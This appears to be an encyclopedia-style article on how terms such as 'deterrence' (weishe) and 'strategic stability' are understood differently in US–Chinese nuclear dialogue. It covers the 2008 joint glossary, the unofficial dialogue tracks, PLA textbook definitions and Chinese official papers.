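# Terminology gaps in US–Chinese nuclear dialogue and the joint glossaries

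## Why wording matters in US–Chinese nuclear talks

American and Chinese scientists, military officers and officials have discussed nuclear weapons together since the late 1980s, mostly in unofficial meetings. Over the years they have found that some central terms mean different things to the two sides. The best-known example is the usual Chinese translation of "deterrence", and another is "strategic stability". In 2008 two groups of scientists, one from each country, published a joint glossary of about 1,000 nuclear terms. The governments of five nuclear powers produced a glossary in 2015, and American and Chinese experts have since tried something similar for artificial intelligence terms.

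Misunderstandings are more dangerous in nuclear talks than in most diplomacy. A government that misreads a nuclear threat may not get the chance to correct its mistake, as a trade negotiator usually can after misreading a clause. Negotiators also need precise definitions to write treaties, as does anyone trying to interpret another country's military posture, according to Physics Today's *US and Chinese scientists craft nuclear glossary* (2008), a short notice that repeats an item from the journal *Science*.

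### Deterrence, compellence and the nuclear vocabulary

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to do something, either by threatening to punish it or by making sure that the act would gain it nothing. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence from compellence, his word for using threats to make an adversary do something. For example, a state practises deterrence when it promises to retaliate if a foreign army crosses its border, and compellence when it starts bombing and promises to stop once the army goes home. The political scientist Glenn Snyder made much the same distinction, between the power to dissuade and the power to coerce or compel. Many Western scholars now use "coercion" more broadly, to cover both deterrence and compellence.

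Deterrence and compellence differ partly in who has to act. A deterrent threat can go unused for decades, and it has worked if nothing happens. Compellence, in Schelling's account, usually means starting something that will stop, or become harmless, only once the opponent responds. The opponent then has to give way visibly, which is one reason to expect compellence to be harder. The National Academy of Sciences' joint 2008 *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* also distinguishes the two by timing, with deterrence aimed at an action that has not yet happened and compellence at one already under way. That is a little narrower than Schelling's version, since a state can also compel an adversary to begin something new, such as handing over territory. Chinese military texts define *weishe*, the usual translation of "deterrence", to include compelling an opponent, so the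 word covers both of the concepts that Schelling and Snyder separated.

The scientists also adopted an American military definition of deterrence as "a state of mind" brought about by a credible threat of unacceptable counteraction. If that definition is right, a threat works partly through the adversary's understanding of it, so a bad translation weakens it.

Nuclear deterrence in the strict sense means preventing a nuclear attack by threatening nuclear retaliation that would do the attacker unacceptable damage. States can broaden it to cover attacks with conventional, chemical or biological weapons. They can also use it to protect their allies, which strategists call extended deterrence.

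Nuclear deterrence depends on having something left to retaliate with. A first strike, in the strict sense, is a nuclear attack so destructive that the victim can no longer mount a major reply. A second strike is the victim's retaliation. Suppose a country has 200 warheads and an attacker can expect to destroy nine in ten of them before launch. Twenty survive, and if the attacker's missile defences stop half of those, ten get through. If the prospect of ten is enough to put the attacker off, the country's second-strike capability works as a deterrent. Two countries are in mutual vulnerability when each can retaliate with nuclear weapons even after the other has struck first. Mutual vulnerability is a condition rather than a policy, so a government can be in it without wanting to be, or without saying so.

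No first use, by contrast, is a pledge never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. It rules out more than first strikes, since firing a single warhead at a fleet would break the pledge even if it left the other side's arsenal untouched. China has made this pledge since its first nuclear test, in 1964. The Pacific Forum (2018), a research institute in Honolulu, recorded the Chinese position at one of its dialogues as no first use together with minimum deterrence. Minimum deterrence means threatening the least damage that will prevent an attack, with the fewest weapons needed. China has built many more warheads since that meeting, so the word "minimum" is harder to take at face value now.

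The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967: China, France, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats call the five the P5 because they also hold the permanent seats on the United Nations Security Council. China did not join the treaty until 1992.

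### Three tracks of dialogue

Specialists classify international talks by who attends and in what capacity. Wheeler's 2014 paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, sets out the usual scheme. In Track I, officials meet as officials, whether publicly or in secret, as Henry Kissinger did on his first missions to Beijing in the early 1970s. Track II brings together people outside government, typically academics, scientists and retired officials. In Track 1.5, serving officials or officers join them in a private capacity.

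Wheeler acknowledges that no firm rule separates Track 1.5 from Track II, and the best-known series of US–Chinese nuclear meetings illustrates this. The "China-US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics" dialogue began in 2004, funded almost entirely by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The Pacific Forum (2024), which ran the dialogue for most of its history, describes it as Track 1.5 because think-tank experts and retired leaders took part alongside officials and active-duty officers. According to Wheeler, people first called the agency's dialogues with China Track II, when only a few officials attended, and changed the label as more officials took part.

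The two governments have held few official nuclear talks, so much of the discussion has taken place in these unofficial meetings. Wheeler writes that American participants learned something about Chinese nuclear policy, but slowly, over many meetings, and that their Chinese counterparts were expert at not answering questions they did not want to answer. Americans also complained that one round seldom built on the last. Wheeler lists "common lexicons" among the more useful products of such talks. Delegates can look up a written definition even if they have forgotten an earlier discussion or were not there for it.

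### The scientists who compared their terms

The 2008 glossary came out of a single Track II channel. The US National Academy of Sciences, a private society of scholars chartered by Congress to advise the government, set up its Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) in 1980. The committee's first task was to talk to Soviet scientists. No other channel existed at the time, according to the National Academies' *CISAC Security Dialogues*. The committee's agendas include subjects that governments find too sensitive for formal talks, and the Academy says the dialogues allow discussion even when official relations are strained.

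The dialogue with China dates from 1988. Wang's *Controlled Exchanges* (2019) reconstructs its beginning from the diary of the committee's chairman, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky. Panofsky had worked on the Manhattan Project and was by then advising the Chinese government on a particle collider in Beijing. The presidents of the two countries' academies of sciences, Frank Press and Zhou Guangzhao, arranged for him to discuss arms control with a group of Chinese scientists during a visit to the collider. Panofsky called the list of expected attendees "somewhat frightening" because they were so senior and several worked directly on nuclear weapons. Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of the Chinese weapons project, headed the list but did not attend the meeting on 23 May. Panofsky still thought it went extremely well. Wang suggests that the dialogue may have helped persuade Beijing to join the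 Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. Chinese leaders had other reasons to do so as well.

CISAC's regular partner in these unofficial talks was the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control (CSGAC). The group formally belongs to the Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament, which describes itself as the country's largest non-governmental peace association. The National Academies place it at the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics in Beijing. Most of the Chinese scientists who worked on the glossary knew the weapons well, because they came from that institute or from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons.

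In their April 2008 preface, the heads of the two glossary teams, Ming-Shih Lu and Tian Dongfeng, looked back on almost 20 years of meetings. The two groups had bilingual participants, professional interpreters, long personal relationships and what Lu and Tian called "strongly shared interests". Even so, they wrote, it was often evident that "differing interpretations of terms" caused difficulty beyond the ordinary work of translation.

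Lu and Tian's evidence is testimony. They did not count misunderstandings, and their preface gives no example of a discussion that went wrong because of one. But they were well placed to know. Poor English can hardly explain all of the trouble, since several of the leading Chinese participants in 1988 had studied in the United States in the 1940s. Hostility between the groups can hardly explain all of it either. In describing the glossary project, the National Academies concluded that the two sides needed to understand how each country uses its terms and what assumptions surround them, as well as how to translate them.

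### Three kinds of problem

"Differing interpretations" can cover several kinds of trouble, and they call for different remedies.

Some terms in one language have no exact equivalent in the other. American weapons officials speak of "nuclear weapons surety", meaning the equipment, people and procedures that together keep the weapons safe, secure, reliable and under control. The National Academy of Sciences glossary translates this as *hewuqi quexinxing*, roughly the "certainty" of nuclear weapons. A Chinese reader could hardly guess the American meaning from that phrase, so the glossary adds a definition, which leaves little to argue about.

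A shared term with different meanings is more likely to mislead, because nobody notices the gap. "Active defence" translates almost word for word into Chinese as *jiji fangyu*, and both militaries use the phrase. For the US military it means limited offensive action and counterattacks that deny an enemy a contested area. Specialists in missile defence use it for shooting down missiles or their warheads, as opposed to sheltering from them. In China it describes the country's whole military strategy, which is to strike only after the enemy has struck, prepare actively to prevent war, and, if war comes, use counterattacks and offensive operations for defensive ends. If an American asked about China's plans for active defence with interceptors in mind, a Chinese officer could give a full and sincere answer about striking second. The interpreter would have made no mistake, and both might go home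 thinking they had discussed the same thing. Setting the definitions side by side helps in such cases.

Some disputes are policy disagreements that defining terms cannot resolve. In the glossary, the scientists paired "no-first-use of nuclear weapons" with the Chinese phrase and left it undefined, presumably because both sides already knew what it meant. China makes this pledge, but the United States does not. Wang notes that even Barack Obama, who won a Nobel Peace Prize for his advocacy of nuclear disarmament, did not commit the country to it. One reason is extended deterrence, since Washington cannot promise never to use nuclear weapons first if it wants to keep the option of using them to answer a conventional attack on an ally. American sceptics also doubt that China would keep its promise in a war it was losing.

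These problems are hard to tell apart because people with a policy dispute often argue it out as a question of fact or definition. Panofsky saw this long before he went to Beijing, when he led the American delegation at technical talks in Geneva in 1959 on how to detect nuclear tests in space. The scientists were supposed to settle the facts before the diplomats took up the politics. Whenever the delegations disagreed, the Soviet scientists held that verification would be easy and the Americans that it would be hard, which suited their respective governments. Panofsky judged the attempt to separate science from politics "essentially a failure". Arguments over definitions can follow government interests in the same way. Agreeing on a term also does not oblige either side to discuss the subject, and Wheeler warns that unofficial talks will not close gaps in knowledge where China wishes to conceal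 its activities or intentions.

The test for each later case, beginning with *weishe*, is therefore whether an explanatory note or a pair of side-by-side definitions would settle the matter. If the two sides already understand each other's words and still disagree, their disagreement is about policy, and a glossary can at most make that clear.

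## Weishe and deterrence

*Weishe* (威慑) combines *wei*, meaning might or an authority that inspires awe, with *she*, meaning to frighten or cow. Neither character implies a particular response from the frightened party. The English word was narrower from the start, since "deter" comes from a Latin verb for frightening someone away. The case that *weishe* means more than "deterrence" rests on Chinese military textbooks rather than on etymology, which is a poor guide to how soldiers talk.

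### Definitions in Chinese military texts

A 2002 supplement to the encyclopedia of China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), defines a strategy of *weishe* as displaying military power, or threatening to use it, "in order to compel an opponent to submit". This covers forcing a government to call off an invasion as well as forcing it to hand over a province. A 2011 PLA volume of military terms has almost the same definition and adds that such strategies can be offensive or defensive.

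Generals Peng Guangqian and Yao Youzhi wrote in *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook that appeared in English in 2005, that *weishe* has two basic roles, to dissuade an opponent from doing something and to persuade it "what ought to be done". In both cases the opponent submits to the will of the side making the threat. The English edition translates *weishe* as "deterrence", so an American reader is told that deterrence can make an opponent act, which contradicts Schelling's definitions.

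Much else in the book would look familiar to that reader. Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, quotes it at length in War on the Rocks' *Peace Through Strength*. Peng and Yao list three conditions for success: adequate forces, the determination to use them, and signals that get both across to the opponent. Blasko points out that Admiral Harry Harris, then head of US Pacific Command, had much the same formula, in which capability times resolve times signalling equals deterrence. (Because Harris multiplied the three, deterrence fails if any of them is zero.)

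Other PLA institutions have since reused the title. The Academy of Military Sciences wrote the 2013 edition, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Chinese Military Updates Chinese Nuclear Strategy* (2015), a set of translated excerpts. The 2020 edition, edited by Xiao Tianliang, comes from the National Defence University. It again gives strategic *weishe* two functions: to stop (*ezhi*) the other side from doing something, and to coerce (*xiepo*) it into doing something. Both, in essence, make the other side submit. Rice's *Understanding Weishe* (2025) prints the original Chinese sentence beside a translation.

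That sentence uses a separate verb for each function, so Chinese officers evidently have the vocabulary to distinguish between stopping an opponent and forcing one to act. They call both weishe because they see them as serving a single purpose.

Dean Cheng, an American specialist on the Chinese military, based his argument on the encyclopedia, Peng and Yao, and other PLA teaching materials. Writers at the National Defence University said in 2004 that *weishe* can prevent the other side from starting a conflict, or weaken its will to resist and so achieve what would otherwise have required a war. According to a 2002 textbook, attackers can also use it to convince a defender that its losses from resisting would be too great. Cheng concluded that *weishe* includes both deterrence and compellence.

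Cheng also claims that the two militaries judge success differently. American officials tend to treat deterrence as a goal in itself. They want to deter attacks on satellites, for example, and have succeeded if nobody attacks one. In the Chinese texts, threatening an opponent's satellites is a way of getting something else, such as an end to Taiwan's moves towards independence. Cheng allows that nuclear weapons may be an exception, because there China does seem to want mainly to avoid being attacked. The difference may therefore matter less in nuclear talks.

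### Rice's "system of strategic coercion"

Daniel Rice, who teaches at the US Marine Corps War College, leaves *weishe* untranslated and tries to reconstruct how the PLA would use it. His main sources are the two later editions of *The Science of Military Strategy* and more specialised PLA books on joint, space and information operations, all dating from 2009 to 2020. He uses them to piece together what he calls China's "system of strategic coercion". Its five domains are nuclear weapons, conventional forces, space, information and "people's war", meaning the mobilisation of the population. Each has its own range of activities, from displays of strength to limited strikes. Leaders can raise or lower the pressure in one or more domains, in peacetime, in a crisis or during a war.

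The air force's steps begin with air shows, weapons tests and routine exercises, followed by patrols, surveillance and the movement of units to forward airfields, and then jamming and small warning strikes. The missile force first shows its units in the media, then test-fires missiles into a designated area, then fires near or over a particular country, and finally carries out a limited strike on that country's territory or assets. Rice places China's September 2024 test of an intercontinental missile over the Pacific on the second step, and the missiles it fired over Taiwan in August 2022 on the third. The space ladder ends with strikes "to cause submission" (*shefu*, which contains the same *she* as *weishe*).

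Rice suggests that "deterrence" is a fair translation for the lower steps and "compellence" or "coercion" for the higher ones. This part of his argument is weaker, because a step's intensity does not determine its purpose. A warning shot can deter if the other side only has to stay where it is, and a military parade can compel if it accompanies a demand to give up an island. To tell deterrence from compellence, an observer has to know what China is asking for, which the ladders leave out.

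Rice also notes that he had only English translations of some books, and that in these he changed "deterrence" back to *weishe*, assuming the original used that word. He acknowledges that Chinese authors use *weishe* most often for deterrence and have other words, *weipo* and *xiepo*, for compellence. The broad definition is well documented, but a Chinese speaker who uses *weishe* may not always have both deterrence and compellence in mind.

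Rice's evidence on nuclear weapons is thinner than the rest of his evidence. The PLA text that sets out the missile force's four steps describes them only for units with conventional warheads. Rice infers that some of the steps may also apply to nuclear units, especially since several Chinese missiles may be able to carry either kind of warhead. Where the 2020 textbook deals with nuclear *weishe* directly, it recommends a "limited and effective" force of medium strength that can threaten an opponent with unacceptable destruction, which an American strategist would readily call deterrence.

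### American practice

English also has a word that covers both deterrence and compellence, "coercion", so the textbook sense of *weishe* is hardly alien to English speakers. *Weishe* could be translated as "coercion", but governments do not like to describe their own policies that way, and the Chinese government's English texts use "deterrence". In the introduction to Li and Zhao's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016), Li Bin writes that the United States is likewise glad to call its nuclear policy deterrence, because American scholars consider deterrence more legitimate than compellence.

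American practice has not always fit these definitions neatly. The South China Morning Post's *As US rivalry intensifies, Chinese strategists call for new approach* (2024) recalls that President Dwight Eisenhower threatened in 1953 to use nuclear weapons to end the Korean War if China refused to negotiate. Historians disagree about how much the threat achieved, but it was compellence by Schelling's definition because China had to act to end it. Wu (2013), in *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations*, quotes the minutes of a 1971 National Security Council meeting at which Henry Kissinger said that the United States could disarm China, though not the Soviet Union. As long as that lasted, he said, Washington could use it "to regulate their actions in local situations".

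Blasko's article describes a similar inconsistency today, with Washington regarding its own operations in the South and East China Seas as deterrence but not seeing China's operations there the same way. Peng and Yao did the reverse, calling Chinese deterrence "self-defensive in essence" and contrasting it with the practice of states that use threats to make others submit.

Cheng and Rice are right about what the PLA textbooks contain, but comparing a Chinese military textbook with an American academic definition exaggerates the gap between the two countries' behaviour. The Chinese definition looks more like a frank description of what large powers do when it is compared with Eisenhower's threat or Kissinger's remark.

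### Chinese suspicion of the word

For decades, Chinese officials avoided describing their own nuclear policy as deterrence, a term they used for what the superpowers did to China. Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the South China Morning Post that the description was long taboo. Jiang compares the feeling of being deterred to that of unarmed villagers when a tyrant stands at the entrance to their village, waving a big stick and threatening anyone who disobeys.

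Xu Weidi, a PLA senior colonel, gives the history behind this in a chapter of Li and Zhao's book. Between 1950 and 1969, Xu writes, China repeatedly faced the risk of nuclear strikes by the United States and the Soviet Union. Mao Zedong called the atomic bomb a paper tiger but also wanted one, because without such weapons "your words will be taken lightly". He thought their main use was to scare people, which is close to the literal sense of *she*, and so told his officials to set one off early. China would own a few, in Mao's phrase, mainly to cancel out the effect of other countries' weapons.

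This was awkward for Beijing, which had a retaliatory force but objected to the usual name for its purpose. According to Wu, a political scientist at Renmin University in Beijing, the government preferred to speak of "nuclear retaliation" (*hebaofu*) and tried to avoid "nuclear *weishe*" (*heweishe*). When it declared its opposition to "nuclear deterrence", Wu writes, it meant nuclear coercion. A 1995 white paper on arms control was more specific and criticised "nuclear deterrence based on the first use of nuclear weapons". An American who thought deterrence prevented nuclear war could easily have seen a nuclear power's opposition to it as hypocrisy.

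Wu would fix the problem by translating "deterrence" as *hezu* (吓阻), roughly "to frighten and block". He notes that Chinese speakers already have *heweiya* for nuclear coercion, and the Chinese title of his article, *中美核关系中的生存、威压与升级*, uses *weiya* where the English title uses "coercion". A glossary note could address this part of the problem.

### Countering coercion

Li Bin, a physicist who once directed arms control research at the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics, writes in *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons* (2015) that *weishe* "actually means 'coercion'" but that calling it "deterrence" is not a translation error. In his account, the word reflects a belief that deterrence and compellence are often impossible to separate, so he does not think a better translation would be enough.

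His argument starts from the American distinction between deterrence, a threat that protects the status quo, and compellence, a threat that tries to change it. This distinction works for a surprise nuclear attack, where it is obvious who is changing the status quo. It is harder to apply if a country seizes some of its neighbour's territory with conventional forces, then threatens to use nuclear weapons against the conventional counterattack its neighbour is preparing. The threat looks like deterrence on its own, but together with the seizure it looks like an attempt to make the neighbour accept a conquest. In a border dispute that has gone on for decades, it may be impossible to establish who moved first, and then the American test cannot be applied.

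Li concludes from this that a country that reserves the right to use nuclear weapons in a conventional war can always use them to shield its own aggression, whatever it calls its policy. If countries reserved nuclear weapons for responding to nuclear attack, Li argues, much of the compellence would disappear. An American could follow every step of this argument for no first use and still reject it for the sake of extended deterrence, so at this point the dispute over *weishe* is about first-use policy.

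Li calls China's own strategy "counter-nuclear coercion", which Xia (2016), in *China's Nuclear Doctrine*, lists as one of four Chinese schools of thought. Li argues that China built nuclear weapons so that other countries could not use theirs to coerce it. This fits fairly well with the government's 2006 white paper on defence, which gives the fundamental goal of the nuclear strategy as deterring other countries "from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against China". Ordinary deterrence aims to prevent the use of nuclear weapons, while counter-coercion also aims to prevent the threat, and works if an opponent decides that making one would be pointless. Li and Nie (2009), in *An Investigation of China–U.S. Strategic Stability*, accordingly count American policymakers' growing interest in nuclear coercion as a source of instability. Arms Control Wonk's *Li Bin on Strategic Stability*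 (2009) remarked that Li and Nie were much more direct in Chinese about the danger being coercion rather than nuclear use.

Other Chinese authors describe the strategy differently. In Xia's survey, Sun Xiangli, a specialist at the weapons institute, calls it self-defensive, and Major General Yao Yunzhu presents it as close to minimum deterrence, partly to help Americans understand it. Gao Yan, a writer on military affairs, argued in 2004 that China's limited deterrence should grow into "comprehensive nuclear deterrence" because of American nuclear threats over Taiwan. Li therefore represents one school of thought, though Li, Sun and Yao would all give nuclear weapons a narrower role than the textbooks give *weishe*.

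Wu objects to relying on the textbooks. He complains that Western experts treat whatever a PLA officer publishes as official policy. In his account, the political leadership decides nuclear strategy, and the missile force, then called the Second Artillery, only carries it out. In the 1980s the Second Artillery circulated its own book of nuclear strategy guidelines to its schools. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, formally criticised the force's leaders in 1989 for doing so.

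Wu mainly criticizes the American political scientist Thomas Christensen, who relied on a 2004 Second Artillery manual. The manual assigns strategic nuclear weapons the task of *fan heweishe*, "anti-nuclear-deterrence", which Wu takes to mean resisting other countries' nuclear threats. Wu also disputes Christensen's reading of the phrase "conventional war under nuclear deterrence". Christensen took it to mean that China would combine nuclear and conventional threats to get its way, but Wu says it describes a conventional war in which the *enemy* might make nuclear threats. The same idea appears in the 2020 textbook, and Rice connects it with a more aggressive use of conventional *weishe*. However, the sentence Rice quotes attributes the situation to the growing number of countries with nuclear weapons, which fits Wu's reading at least as well.

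Wu's last argument is that a country cannot coerce others with weapons it has promised not to use first. The argument is good if the promise is believable, and Wu thinks decades of repetition have made the promise hard to abandon. But nuclear pressure does not always need an explicit threat. Schelling wrote of "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state lets a crisis become more dangerous and relies on the other side to back down first. China could do that without breaking its pledge, and Wu acknowledges that Americans worry about this.

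The meaning of *weishe* also depends on who is speaking. Li (2011), in *Promoting Effective China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dialogue*, reported that China's nuclear scientists, who had taken their vocabulary from Western literature and United Nations documents, used the word to mean deterrence, while most of the PLA used it to mean coercion. An American delegate at a meeting with both groups could therefore hear Chinese participants use it in two senses.

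### A Chinese theory of deterrence

Some younger Chinese strategists now want to develop their own theory of *weishe*. In September 2024 Jiang published a paper in the Chinese-language *Journal of International Security Studies* calling for an "independent knowledge system" of deterrence theory, and two months later the *South China Morning Post* described the small group promoting this idea. Jiang argues that Chinese scholars imported deterrence theory from the West in the 1980s and have added little since. One of the ideas they imported was mutually assured destruction, the doctrine that neither superpower would attack because each could destroy the other. Jiang considers it a product of the US–Soviet arms race and thinks that new technology has changed the conditions for deterrence. He thinks artificial intelligence could make nuclear weapons more accurate and help conventional weapons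 attack nuclear systems.

Wang Hongzhang, of the missile force's command college, wrote in 2012 that Western theories could not solve China's problems with nuclear deterrence. Yang Yuan, of the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, warned in 2021 that Chinese strategists were neglecting the subject.

Jiang expects a separate Chinese theory to help narrow the gap in vocabulary, because China has a growing arsenal to explain and few concepts to explain it with. A published framework would show other countries what China would do in particular circumstances. He also wants Chinese researchers to start by understanding American theory correctly. His position on policy is conservative, and he sees little evidence that China's underlying strategy has changed much. But he describes the field as "very niche", so his paper is weak evidence of future official doctrine.

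### The phrase in the 2022 Party Congress report

In October 2022 Xi Jinping opened the 20th Congress of the Chinese Communist Party with a report that sets the country's direction for at least five years. In the official English version, China "will establish a strong system of strategic deterrence". The Chinese phrase is *dazao qiangda zhanlüe weishe liliang tixi* (打造强大战略威慑力量体系), which Rice translates as "build a strong strategic *weishe* force system". The official English omits *liliang*, the word for "forces". According to the South China Morning Post, no earlier congress report had made such a pledge, though the five-year plan of 2021 had called for "high-standard strategic deterrence".

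An American official who reads "strategic deterrence" in a Chinese text will probably think of nuclear weapons, because the phrase usually refers to them in Washington. The official would naturally infer that China wants to be sure it can retaliate, and that its new silos and submarines are meant to protect some warheads from a first strike. On that reading, the sensible response might be to talk about mutual vulnerability.

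If the phrase were "strategic coercion" instead, the official would picture China acquiring the means to make Taiwan, Japan or the United States give way. Missile tests and air patrols would look like parts of one campaign, backed by a nuclear arsenal meant to discourage anyone from interfering. More missile defences and more forces in the Pacific would seem the obvious response, and China would then see them as the coercion it says it is guarding against.

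Translating *weishe* as "deterrence" leaves out the second function in the PLA's definition, and translating it as "coercion" understates the first. Both translations may also mislead readers about the scope of strategic *weishe*, which in the 2020 textbook includes conventional forces, space, information and popular mobilisation. Even a reader who knows this cannot tell from eleven or twelve characters what China intends to do with its nuclear forces.

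### Evidence about nuclear forces

The size of the arsenal is the most visible evidence, and it fits both readings. Lyle Goldstein, in Defense Priorities' *Raising the minimum* (2022), interprets the build-up as an attempt to secure China's ability to strike back, not to gain superiority over the United States. Ellis (2025), in *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China*, accepts that China's forces long looked consistent with a purely defensive strategy but argues that developments since the late 2010s have changed that. The Arms Control Association's *Underlying Challenges and Near-Term Opportunities for Engaging China* raises a third possibility, that American strategists see too much design in a rather disorganised expansion.

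The kind of forces China builds would be better evidence about the defensive reading. Li argues in the 2016 book that a country that wants to threaten first use against a nuclear-armed rival must be able to destroy much of the rival's arsenal, or it invites ruinous retaliation. That requires more weapons than the rival has and very good intelligence about where the rival's weapons are. Chinese progress towards such a capability would therefore count against the defensive reading, as would deploying small nuclear weapons for battlefield use. China developed the technology for one of these, the neutron bomb, but according to Li decided against deploying it because it did not fit with no first use.

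Readiness and training matter too. Xia quotes Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher, who argued before 2013 that a country with a sincere no-first-use policy should have a much smaller and simpler force, on much lower alert, than a state that might strike first. Zhang noted that China stored its warheads apart from its missiles and trained its crews on the assumption that they would have to absorb a nuclear attack before firing. That was strong evidence for the narrow reading at the time. A larger force at higher readiness weakens that evidence, although a country that feared a disarming first strike might make the same changes. Training is harder to observe than silos but is better evidence of intentions, as would be any Chinese statement attaching conditions to the pledge.

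The most direct evidence would be what Beijing demanded in a crisis while it displayed or alerted its nuclear forces. "Deterrence" would be the right word if it demanded only that nobody attack China with nuclear weapons, and "compellence" if it demanded that Taiwan open talks on unification or that American ships leave.

Even this test might fail in a war over Taiwan. China could attack with conventional forces alone and rely on its nuclear weapons only to discourage an American nuclear response, without breaking its pledge. Chinese officials would call that deterrence. An American could follow Li's advice to look at both steps and conclude that the arsenal was helping to force a change in the status quo, but Beijing would answer that Taiwan is already part of China.

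## Different meanings of strategic stability

Western strategists usually call a nuclear relationship stable if neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up its nuclear force (arms race stability). Saalman (2022) gives this standard breakdown in *Multidomain Deterrence and Strategic Stability in China*. She reports that Chinese and Russian experts often find the term "strategic stability" vague and abstract, and sometimes think it hinders arms control.

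Crisis stability depends heavily on where countries keep their weapons. If two rivals keep all their missiles in a few known silos, whichever fires first can destroy most of the other's force. In a crisis, each then has a reason to fire first, even if neither wants a war. Moving some missiles to submarines weakens that reason, since the attacker would suffer retaliation anyway. Arms race stability can break down in peacetime, for example when one country builds interceptors, its rival builds more warheads to be sure of getting some through, and the first country sees the new warheads as a threat.

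The United States and the Soviet Union used the narrow sense of strategic stability in a joint statement in June 1990 (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). They said they would seek agreements that "improve survivability, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and establish an appropriate relationship between offensive and defensive weapons. They also wanted fewer warheads on each missile, since an attacker who uses two warheads to destroy a missile gains if it carries ten warheads but loses if it carries one.

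The two governments thus treated defences as part of strategic stability, which is relevant to China's complaints about American interceptors. They did not mention alliances, territorial disputes or respect for each other's political systems. Others have since stretched the term, in China and elsewhere. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment (2013) complained that the Russian government used it like "diplomatic spackling paste", sometimes applying it to imbalances in conventional forces as well as threats to Russia's nuclear weapons.

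### Chinese experts and Chinese leaders

The physicist Li Bin describes two schools of Chinese thought on strategic stability in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*. Men Honghua of Tongji University represents a holistic school, which understands the term as comprehensive stability between nations and treats nuclear weapons as one factor among many. Li and the military scholar Lu Yin belong to a "reductionist" school, which uses the Western definition: low incentives to launch nuclear attacks or engage in arms races.

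According to Li, the holistic school has wide influence among international relations scholars and foreign policy practitioners. The reductionists have less academic influence, but they often take part in nuclear dialogues. American delegates therefore spend much of their time with Chinese experts who already share their definition of strategic stability, and could easily overestimate how far Beijing shares it.

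In the Carnegie Endowment report *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, Tong Zhao (2024) writes that Chinese nuclear experts and political leaders understand "strategic stability" differently. Many of the experts have largely accepted the Western definition and believe that mutual vulnerability makes both arms races and nuclear use less likely. The political leaders have never accepted that definition and use the term for the overall stability of a relationship. With the United States, this means above all that Washington accepts the legitimacy of China's political system, coexists peacefully with China and respects its "core interests". Zhao found the term so confusing that he dropped it from the report and called the broad meaning "political stability".

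The political scientist Logan, in *Chinese Views of Strategic Stability*, found a mixture of the two senses in a large body of Chinese-language sources. Chinese authors say strategic stability depends on four things: mutual vulnerability, the overall state of relations, the taboo against using nuclear weapons, and beliefs about whether anyone could control a nuclear war once it began. Those beliefs matter because a government that expects to keep a nuclear war small may be more willing to start one. Chinese strategists think all four are weakening, partly because of the United States. They could cite Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) quotes him as wanting "rationally employable, limited options" for managing escalation. Colby presents such options as a way to address the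 danger of escalation, but Logan's account suggests that Chinese strategists would probably think they add to it.

Chinese usage has also changed over time. *U.S. Nuclear Posture Review* (Saalman 2011) reports that strategic stability traditionally reflected a concern with balance, before the discussion widened to nuclear terrorism and disarmament. *Placing a Renminbi Sign on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Reductions* (Saalman 2013) describes a later Chinese argument that economic interdependence is itself a source of strategic stability. This was in tension with an older argument that China lacked the "comprehensive national power" (its combined political, economic and military weight) to take part in strategic stability talks or nuclear reductions. The older argument became harder to defend as China grew richer.

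Christopher Twomey, an American scholar who finds Chinese writing on nuclear stability "thin and politicized", concludes that China ties nuclear stability to friendly political relations. If so, American and Russian warhead cuts would do little to reassure Beijing.

### "Global strategic stability" in official papers

In official papers, the Chinese government usually refers to "global strategic stability" and says that the United States is damaging it. In its 2019 defence white paper (quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, FAS 2019), it accused Washington of having "undermined global strategic stability" and of adding to its capacity in nuclear weapons, space, cyber operations and missile defence.

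*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper published by China's State Council Information Office in November 2025, says that global strategic stability "faces severe threats". It blames "a certain country", plainly the United States, for keeping a huge stockpile and improving its ability to fight a nuclear war. It criticises American withdrawal from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences and from the later treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. It also objects to Golden Dome, the missile defence system President Donald Trump announced in 2025, and to American intermediate-range missiles in Asia and Europe. The paper argues that spreading such weapons through alliances undermines "global strategic balance and stability".

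Most of this is compatible with the narrow sense. Interceptors reduce the number of retaliating warheads that arrive. Intermediate-range missiles based near China could matter even with conventional warheads if they can reach Chinese launchers or command posts quickly. Chinese experts made similar complaints long before Golden Dome. According to the Carnegie Endowment's (2010) summary of Saalman's findings, they told her that Washington advocated strategic stability while tracking Chinese nuclear submarines in the South China Sea and planning to put conventional warheads on nuclear-capable ballistic missiles. An attacker could use such missiles against nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons first, and the country under attack might not know whether the incoming warheads were nuclear. The experts said such American actions also made it difficult for China to be open about its own forces.

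Alliances are harder to fit into this meaning of strategic stability. The white paper condemns extended deterrence, but a promise to protect an ally does not itself destroy Chinese warheads. The missiles and radars that come with the promise, however, may help destroy them.

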